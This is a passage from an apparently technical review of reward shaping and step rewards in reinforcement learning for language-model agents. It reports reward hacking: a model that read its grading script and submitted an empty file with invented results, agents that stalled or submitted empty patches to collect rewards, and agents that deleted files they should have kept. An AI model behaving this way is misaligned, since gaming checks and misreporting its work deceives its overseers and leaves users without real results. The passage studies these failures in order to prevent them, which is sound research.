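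The public score is a sign of progress, and the agents pursued it instead of a model that works on new data. But their instructions were to raise it. The benchmark also tests finished commercial models without varying how they were trained, so it can't show whether rewards for intermediate steps made them more likely to cheat.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. One task required a five-step pipeline ending in a trained model and a report. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then completed the checklist without doing the work, by submitting an empty file with invented results.

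R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. The developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples, but the models' later training also differed in other ways. Thaman did not test shaping.

### The case for checking the steps

More supervision of the steps might close the many shortcuts that outcome-only training leaves open. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a check of the final answer gives the same reward to a sound solution and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, raises a similar problem with successful attempts, in which the outcome reward strengthens everything, including invalid and repeated tool calls. The model's developers therefore reduce the credit for messages that contain an error,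 but only where the credit is positive, so that failed attempts still count fully against the agent.

Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that checking the outcome is not enough when agents deal with real people. For example, an agent might settle a billing dispute by phoning someone who has asked not to be called. This is unacceptable, but a check of the outcome can't detect it, and breaking the rule may even have helped settle the dispute. Li and Shi add a penalty to each action that a program can identify as a violation.

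On command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model given only outcome rewards took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per episode across five runs, such as deleting files it should have kept. Adding the penalty reduced the average to 0.66. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty, up from 4 without it, so it had not simply become passive.

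These penalties are not differences of potentials, and they shouldn't be. If later rewards canceled the penalty for deleting a database by the end of the episode, the agent's best policy would still be to delete the database whenever that helped. Policy invariance is desirable when the outcome reward includes everything the operator cares about, but if it leaves something out, the designer needs a reward that changes the best policy.

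A penalty can also turn an agent away from its task. When Li and Shi trained with the penalty and no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They argue that bad moves are much easier to verify than progress. A program can recognize a command that deletes a database, but it can't easily determine whether reading another log file brings the repair closer.

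Ma and colleagues tried a more ambitious check, in which the agent has to say after each search whether the results helped and cite the passages it relied on. In some steps the software then replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text, and the agent earns reward if it becomes less confident that the results helped. The trained agent answered 67.2% of one set of questions correctly and 78.0% of another, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. When its search results were blanked out, it said that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool. The agent had also learned from demonstrations by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, so the comparison with DeepResearcher mixes the effect of the demonstrations with that of the step rewards, although the demonstrations alone gave much lower scores of 45.5% and 41.9%.

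Other results favour step rewards but don't measure shortcuts directly. A data-analysis agent in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reached 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, better than the same kind of agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent's choices became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after 200 steps. In *OpenReward*, a model searched too little when trained only on final outcomes and too much when rewarded for every search. However, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks, and traces much of their weakness to groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

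The evidence that step checks reduce shortcuts is stronger for checks on specific actions that a program can recognize than for a judge that scores the general quality of each step.

### Process reward up, success down

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, followed both rewards through the same training run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using four types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, making a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions. One language model scored every turn for quality. The outcome score came from fixed measurements, a different language model, or both, depending on the task. The algorithm was GRPO with an extra term,

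A = A_outcome + λA_process,

where A_process compares a turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number, and λ sets its weight.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the outcome reward declined after update 30 of 50 while the process reward kept rising. The table shows the final results on new films. An attempt is "cut off" if it reaches a limit before the agent finishes.

| Training | Overall score | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt |
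|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| With process reward, faded out midway | 0.447 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

The fixed-weight agent looked at more images and corrected itself more often than the outcome-only agent, as a careful editor would, but then often failed to deliver anything. It scored 0.482 on choosing shots, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about what it would have scored by selecting every available shot.

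The agent in the last row of the table had the same tasks, judges and process reward for the first 20 updates, but the researchers then reduced λ to zero by update 30. It didn't collapse, so the continued process reward probably caused the late decline. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent that collapsed had overused behaviour the judge scored highly until it ran out of turns.

The formula compares scores within each turn number, so they average zero there, and an attempt doesn't gain a positive total just by being long. A more specific possible explanation is that, at any turn, some attempts are gathering evidence while others are submitting a result. If the judge scores gathering evidence more highly, submitting the result gets a negative process advantage just when the agent should stop. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

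The exception was sound and transitions, the task type with the longest attempts, where the fixed process reward raised the score from 0.201 to 0.239. This is also the only task type where language models did all the scoring, so the gain is a little less certain than the losses elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained agent four times, but the comparison appears to rest on one training run per method.

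The process reward here is a quality score for each turn, not a subgoal bonus or a difference of potentials. MiRA's success rate also fell when its progress reward had too much weight, and in the Dark Room study the agent's predictions became perfect as its successes disappeared. The three rewards are quite different, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular design. None of these experiments shows whether the agent failed because it kept reward that it should have had to give back or because the judge was wrong about what counts as progress.

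### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could test this theory by training the same model on the same tasks under six conditions. These would combine three shaping options (no shaping, a bonus that the agent keeps, and the same scores used as a potential that returns to zero at the end) with either a strict outcome check or a deliberately weak one. A hidden test of the end state, which never affects the reward, would measure true success. For the shop, the test could make real payments with several brands of card. The table shows the conditions under which the agent should learn to prefer signs of progress if the theory is right.

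| Shaping | Strict outcome check | Weak outcome check |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes, because of the check |
| Bonus the agent keeps | Yes, because of the bonus | Yes, for both reasons |
| Potential that returns to zero | No | Yes, because of the check |

Helff and colleagues have in effect run the top row's experiment on puzzles. Zhao and colleagues compared no shaping with one kind of uncorrected step reward. The bottom row's experiment would test whether the theorem's guarantee holds in practice. It needs an algorithm with a critic, because the potential used in that row cancels out when GRPO compares whole attempts.

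Because a safe potential can also slow learning, the researcher would have to record more than success rates. The records would also need to cover how many subgoals the agents complete in failed attempts, how often they repeat a rewarded step, and how often they falsely claim success. A seventh condition, in which the agent sees the list of subgoals but gets no reward for completing them, would show how much of the change comes from the list. Each condition would need several training runs, since single runs of the same method can produce very different results.

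## Ways to keep the guidance and limit the distortion

Removing intermediate rewards stops an agent from chasing them, but on a long task the agent may then learn very little. Milder repairs discussed earlier include setting the final potential to zero, adding penalties that can only lower a reward, and listing the subgoals in the prompt without rewarding them. Other repairs keep the bonus but change when the agent receives it, how long it lasts, or how it combines with the outcome reward. A simple test for each of these, using the shop example, is whether the agent can still come to prefer the patch, which works 30% of the time, to the rollback, which works 60% of the time.

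### Paying a bonus and taking it back

The theorem requires a potential, but many useful bonuses aren't defined by one. Exploration bonuses, for example, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar places, so they depend on everything it has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced PBIM, a method for converting such bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when PBIM subtracts all of them.

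A later paper by Forbes and colleagues generalizes this to GRM (Generalized Reward Matching), which lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. If F_t is the bonus at step t, the agent receives

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t, and m(t, i) is the share of bonus i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no repayment may come before its bonus. The factor γ^(i−t) makes late repayments larger, so that each has the same discounted value as the bonus it cancels.

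Suppose an episode lasts three steps, the agent ticks a checklist item worth 0.9 at each step, and γ = 0.9.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.44 |
| GRM, repaying one step later | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| PBIM, repaying at the end | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.11 | 0 |

At step 2, the agent receives a bonus of 0.9, and GRM subtracts the first bonus, which has grown to 0.9/0.9 = 1. At step 3, GRM subtracts the second bonus and immediately cancels the third, because there is no later step at which to subtract it.

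When the agent chooses an action, its earlier bonuses are already fixed, and so is the discounted amount still to be subtracted for them. Any bonus it receives from then on will cancel out completely. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to the value of every available action, so the best policy doesn't change. This argument holds only if a bonus doesn't depend on later actions, so it doesn't cover scores from a judge that reads the finished episode.

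In the shop, with γ = 1, PBIM gives the same rewards as a checklist potential that returns to zero, so PBIM can look better only while the agent is still learning. Forbes and colleagues also prove that GRM covers the same set of rewards as potential-based shaping that meets their condition for keeping the best policies. GRM's advantage is convenience, since the designer can start from a bonus instead of a potential.

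### How long to wait before repayment

In PBIM, Forbes and colleagues deliberately wait until the end of the episode to deduct the bonuses. An untrained agent doesn't anticipate the deduction, so the bonuses can guide it for a while before it learns that they cancel out. But if most bonuses are positive, the large deduction can also teach the agent that late states are bad, and in a search task these usually include the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested versions that first subtract the average bonus from each bonus.

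The main test was a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus shrank with each visit to the same position, which gave the agent a reason to delay finishing. The table shows the setting in which the bonus distorted the agent's incentives most. Unless noted otherwise, the PBIM and GRM rows use the version with the average subtracted.

| Reward | Average steps to the goal | Training steps needed |
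|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | Not learned | – |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, average not subtracted | Not learned | – |
| PBIM | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, repaying after 10 steps | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, repaying after 1 step | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took about 24 more steps than the agents with GRM. PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM, but its agent was still taking 51 steps when training ended.

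Discounting causes a worse problem in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent that explores at random almost never scores. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, so with γ = 0.99 for the bonuses, a bonus from the first step can grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before PBIM subtracts it. The agent responded to these penalties by standing still and never scored a point. GRM with a delay of one step did better but still scored below the plain exploration bonus.

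This failure may matter less for language models because developers commonly set γ to 1, as Yang and colleagues note, and the deduction that later cancels a bonus is then the same size as the bonus. With MiRA's γ of 0.9, cancelling a bonus from the first of 64 steps at the last step would take a deduction about 760 times as large. At any γ, the converted bonuses also have no effect when GRPO compares the discounted totals of whole attempts, just as a closed potential has none.

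### Correcting the bonus with value estimates

Forbes, Wang and colleagues propose a different conversion, ADOPS, which doesn't take the bonus back. It changes a bonus F only when F would reverse a judgement based on the outcome. The method needs two critics, one that predicts the outcome return (with values Q_E and V_E) and one that predicts future bonuses (V_I).

If an action is worse than the policy's average on outcomes alone (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS lowers the bonus until

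Q_E + F + γV_I(s′) < V_E + V_I(s).

The action then remains worse than average with the bonuses included. If the action is at least as good as average on outcomes, ADOPS raises the bonus until the left side is at least as large as the right. If the relevant condition already holds, ADOPS does not change the bonus.

Suppose the shop's agent has reproduced the bug, each route is a single action, α = γ = 1, and the policy chooses each route half the time. The patch would earn another 2/3 from the checklist.

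| | Rollback | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| With the remaining bonuses | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| After the ADOPS correction | 0.783 | Just under 0.783 |

The average with bonuses is 0.783, so ADOPS raises the rollback to that level and lowers the patch to slightly below it. This restores the correct order, but the rollback now leads by only 10⁻⁷, the margin the researchers built into the method, while its true lead is 0.3. At this point in training, the agent would learn almost nothing from the corrected rewards about which route to choose.

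The proof that ADOPS keeps the same optimal policies assumes that values are exact and that training doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. Under these assumptions, ADOPS covers bonuses that depend on later actions and tasks that never end. It also permits harmless bonuses that GRM would cancel, such as one that doubles the outcome reward.

The correction can be wrong when the critics are inaccurate. If the outcome critic wrongly rates the patch above average, ADOPS will protect the patch. The researchers therefore tested a second version that starts without the correction and phases it in as the critics improve. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, this version scored highest and beat the plain exploration bonus, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs of each. The original ADOPS also scored above the plain bonus on average, and both versions clearly beat GRM.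 A developer who trains with GRPO would have to add the critics that GRPO was designed to avoid.

### Why a potential learned from advice can mislead

The 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues starts from advice, meaning any extra reward that a person or program might give for particular actions. It learns a potential, Φ(s, a), which has a value for each state and action. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would stay the same if these values started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that this claim was mistaken.

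Shaping lowers each action's value by that action's current potential. Here the potential differs between actions, so shaping can change how they rank. The original proof used the starting potential, zero, at every step, which is correct only for the agent's first action. As the potential converges, its difference between successive steps approaches the advice, so the agent effectively receives the advice as an ordinary bonus.

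In the shop, suppose the advice gives 1/3 for each checklist item. The method learns a potential equal to the negative of the advice still to come. After the agent has reproduced the bug, this potential settles at 0 for the rollback and −2/3 for the patch. Shaping leaves the rollback's value at 0.6 but raises the patch's value from 0.3 to 0.3 + 2/3 ≈ 0.97, so the agent prefers the patch.

Adding the current potential back before comparing the actions restores 0.6 and 0.3. Behboudian and colleagues tested this correction on a grid of four squares. When the advice rewarded moves away from the goal, the corrected method learned the shortest route and the original method didn't, even with extra exploration. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice pushes the potential further below zero during training. The correction uses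 the latest potential, while the agent's value estimates still reflect older potentials closer to zero. The correction therefore subtracts too much and discourages the actions the advice supports.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values from the outcome and a separate set of values from the advice, and it picks the action with the highest

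Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where Φ is again the negative of the expected advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner with some useful experience, and it can find the best policy if enough training remains. Bahrpeyma classes this as recovery of the best policy in the limit, a weaker guarantee than the exact invariance of PBIM and GRM.

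In the shop, the agent would prefer the patch as long as ξ is above 0.45. If the weight fades over 100 episodes and the agent's value estimates stay accurate, the preference lasts for about 55 episodes and then reverses.

PIES sped up learning with good advice on a larger grid and on the pole-balancing task, and it still found the best route on the small grid when the advice was bad. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed separately for each kind of advice. On the small grid, the weight faded over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice.

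Fading can also remove help that the agent still needs. Forbes, Wang and colleagues applied the same schedule directly to the exploration bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. In Zhao and colleagues' film-trailer experiment, the agent did better when the process reward faded out. That agent could still learn from a graded outcome score, whereas an agent that stops exploring in *Montezuma's Revenge* finds almost no points.

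Fading too slowly is also risky. In the Dark Room study, an early fade prevented the collapse but a slow one didn't. This suggests tying the fade to the agent's results instead of a fixed schedule, though none of these experiments tested such a rule. For example, the fade could start once most groups of attempts contain both successes and failures.

### Paying step rewards only after a larger condition

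Simply adding up the rewards had ruined Sun and colleagues' software-repair agent, so they instead ranked the rewards by importance and set a threshold, or gate, for the more important ones. If a more important reward doesn't reach its threshold, the agent gets none of the rewards ranked below it.

The reward gives priority to the outcome. An attempt scores −2 if the agent never submits, −1 if it submits without changing the code, 0 if its patch fails the tests, and 10 if the patch works. Each turn can also earn up to 0.4, with 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 depending on the tool. An outcome gate set at 0 removes these step rewards from any attempt with a negative outcome score, so an agent must submit a change to the code to keep them.

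It isn't clear from the paper whether a patch that fails the tests passes the gate. Such a patch scores 0, which equals the threshold. The formula withholds the step rewards at that score, but the accompanying description and the experiments with other gate values imply that the agent keeps them.

On the second reading, the rule removes a strong incentive to stall. Without the gate, an agent that works for all 15 turns and never submits can earn −2 + 6 = 4 points, while one that submits a failing patch after five turns can earn at most 2. The ungated agent learned to stall, often by repeating a text-search command until it ran out of turns. With the gate, the stalling agent gets −2, while the agent that submits can still earn up to 2.

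The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Changed the code and submitted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

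The gate prevented the collapse but didn't teach the agent to repair software. Most of the new submissions were empty. Before this training, about 41% of submissions contained a change to the code, and after 75 gated steps only about 24% did. An empty submission scores one point more than no submission, so the agent had some reason to submit without changing the code. On a second benchmark, made up of Linux kernel crashes, the share of attempts that ended in a submission rose from 22% to 86% and the share that changed the code rose from 12% to 42%, but the agent solved none of the tasks.

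Whether a gate protects the shop depends on which event opens it. Both routes end in a submitted repair, so a gate that opens on submission changes nothing, and the patch still scores higher once α exceeds 0.45. If the gate opens only when payments work, the rollback scores 0.6 + 0.2α and the patch scores 0.3 + 0.3α. The patch then scores higher only when α exceeds 3, a much safer limit. If the agent can earn the "tests pass" bonus repeatedly, that limit falls to 3/(N + 1) for N repeats. At α = 0.1, the patch needs 30 repeats to score higher, compared with 8 without the gate.

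The strict gate also removes all partial credit for failed attempts. When Sun and colleagues opened the gate only for working patches, submissions and code changes improved more slowly than when any submission opened it. With no gate, both fell to zero. An intermediate gate therefore makes sense for an agent that almost never succeeds, though how much it protects depends on the condition that opens it.

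### Valuing a chain of steps by its weakest step

When an agent's return is the sum of its step scores, it can raise the return by adding steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) removes this incentive with a method called PURE, designed for models that reason through problems in steps. A separate model scores each step, and training maximizes the expected value of

min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

so the lowest score determines the value of the whole response. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Five more steps at 0.9 would raise their sum from 1.9 to 6.4, but the minimum would stay at 0.2. Yang and colleagues' survey, as mentioned earlier, credits this kind of valuation with a substantial reduction in the gaming of step scores.

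The rule needs a quality score for each step. With a checklist reward, most steps complete no item and score zero, so nearly every attempt would have a minimum of zero. Even with quality scores, the rule can penalize useful exploration, because an agent often has to try things that look unpromising. If one of those steps scores 0.2, later steps can't raise the attempt's value above 0.2.

Taking the minimum also doesn't protect against a judge with a systematic preference. Suppose the judge gives reproducing the bug 0.9, rolling back 0.5 because it looks crude, and both writing the patch and running the tests 0.8. The minimum is 0.5 for the rollback and 0.8 for the patch, so an agent trained on this value alone would choose the patch. If the designer adds the minimum to the outcome reward with weight β, the patch gets the higher total reward once β exceeds 1. With the sum of the scores, the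 threshold is about 0.27. Taking the minimum helps here because the patch no longer benefits from having more steps, but the judge's bias against rollbacks remains.

### Checks during training

A designer can catch many of these faults with records that are easy to keep. The software should score each state once, when the agent arrives, and reuse that score when the agent leaves. If a noisy judge scored the same state twice, the two scores could differ and leave an error that doesn't cancel over the episode. Reusing scores also saves money, because an episode of 64 steps needs at most 65 scores instead of 128.

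Strict shaping also allows a simple test of the code. The discounted shaping rewards in every episode should add up to minus the weighted potential of the first state, or to zero under PBIM and GRM. In the shop, where the checklist potential starts at zero, a total of 1 after a completed checklist would mean that the final potential was not set to zero. The same test would catch a missing discount or a badly handled change of subgoal.

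The designer should log the shaping reward and the outcome reward separately. When Sun and colleagues trained without a gate, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. A designer who plotted only the total would have seen steady improvement until the agent had almost stopped submitting.

It also helps to compare how the two rewards rank whole episodes, but the shaping reward needs to be on its own for this. Suppose the shop's agent keeps its checklist bonus with α = 1. A successful rollback earns 1.33 in total and a failed patch earns 1, so every success outscores every failure. The combined reward looks perfect by this test even though the patch has the higher average, 1.3 compared with 0.93. Ranking by the checklist bonus alone exposes the problem. If the agent takes each route half the time and ties count as half, the successful episode has the higher bonus in only about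 35% of pairs of one success and one failure, which is worse than chance. The designer should also compare average rewards by route, and repeat both comparisons during training, because the agent's behaviour may move towards cases that the judge scores badly. (If the potential returns to zero at the end, the score just before the last step can take the place of the total.)

Finally, the designer can finish training on the outcome reward alone, so that the last updates no longer favour the checklist. The switch has to happen while the agent still tries different approaches. If the shop's agent chooses the rollback 5% of the time, about 19% of groups of four attempts will include one, and training can reinforce it because it works better. If the agent chooses it 0.1% of the time, only about 0.4% of groups will. The designer should save a copy of the model before the switch and compare both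 versions on new tasks, using a stricter test than the outcome reward.
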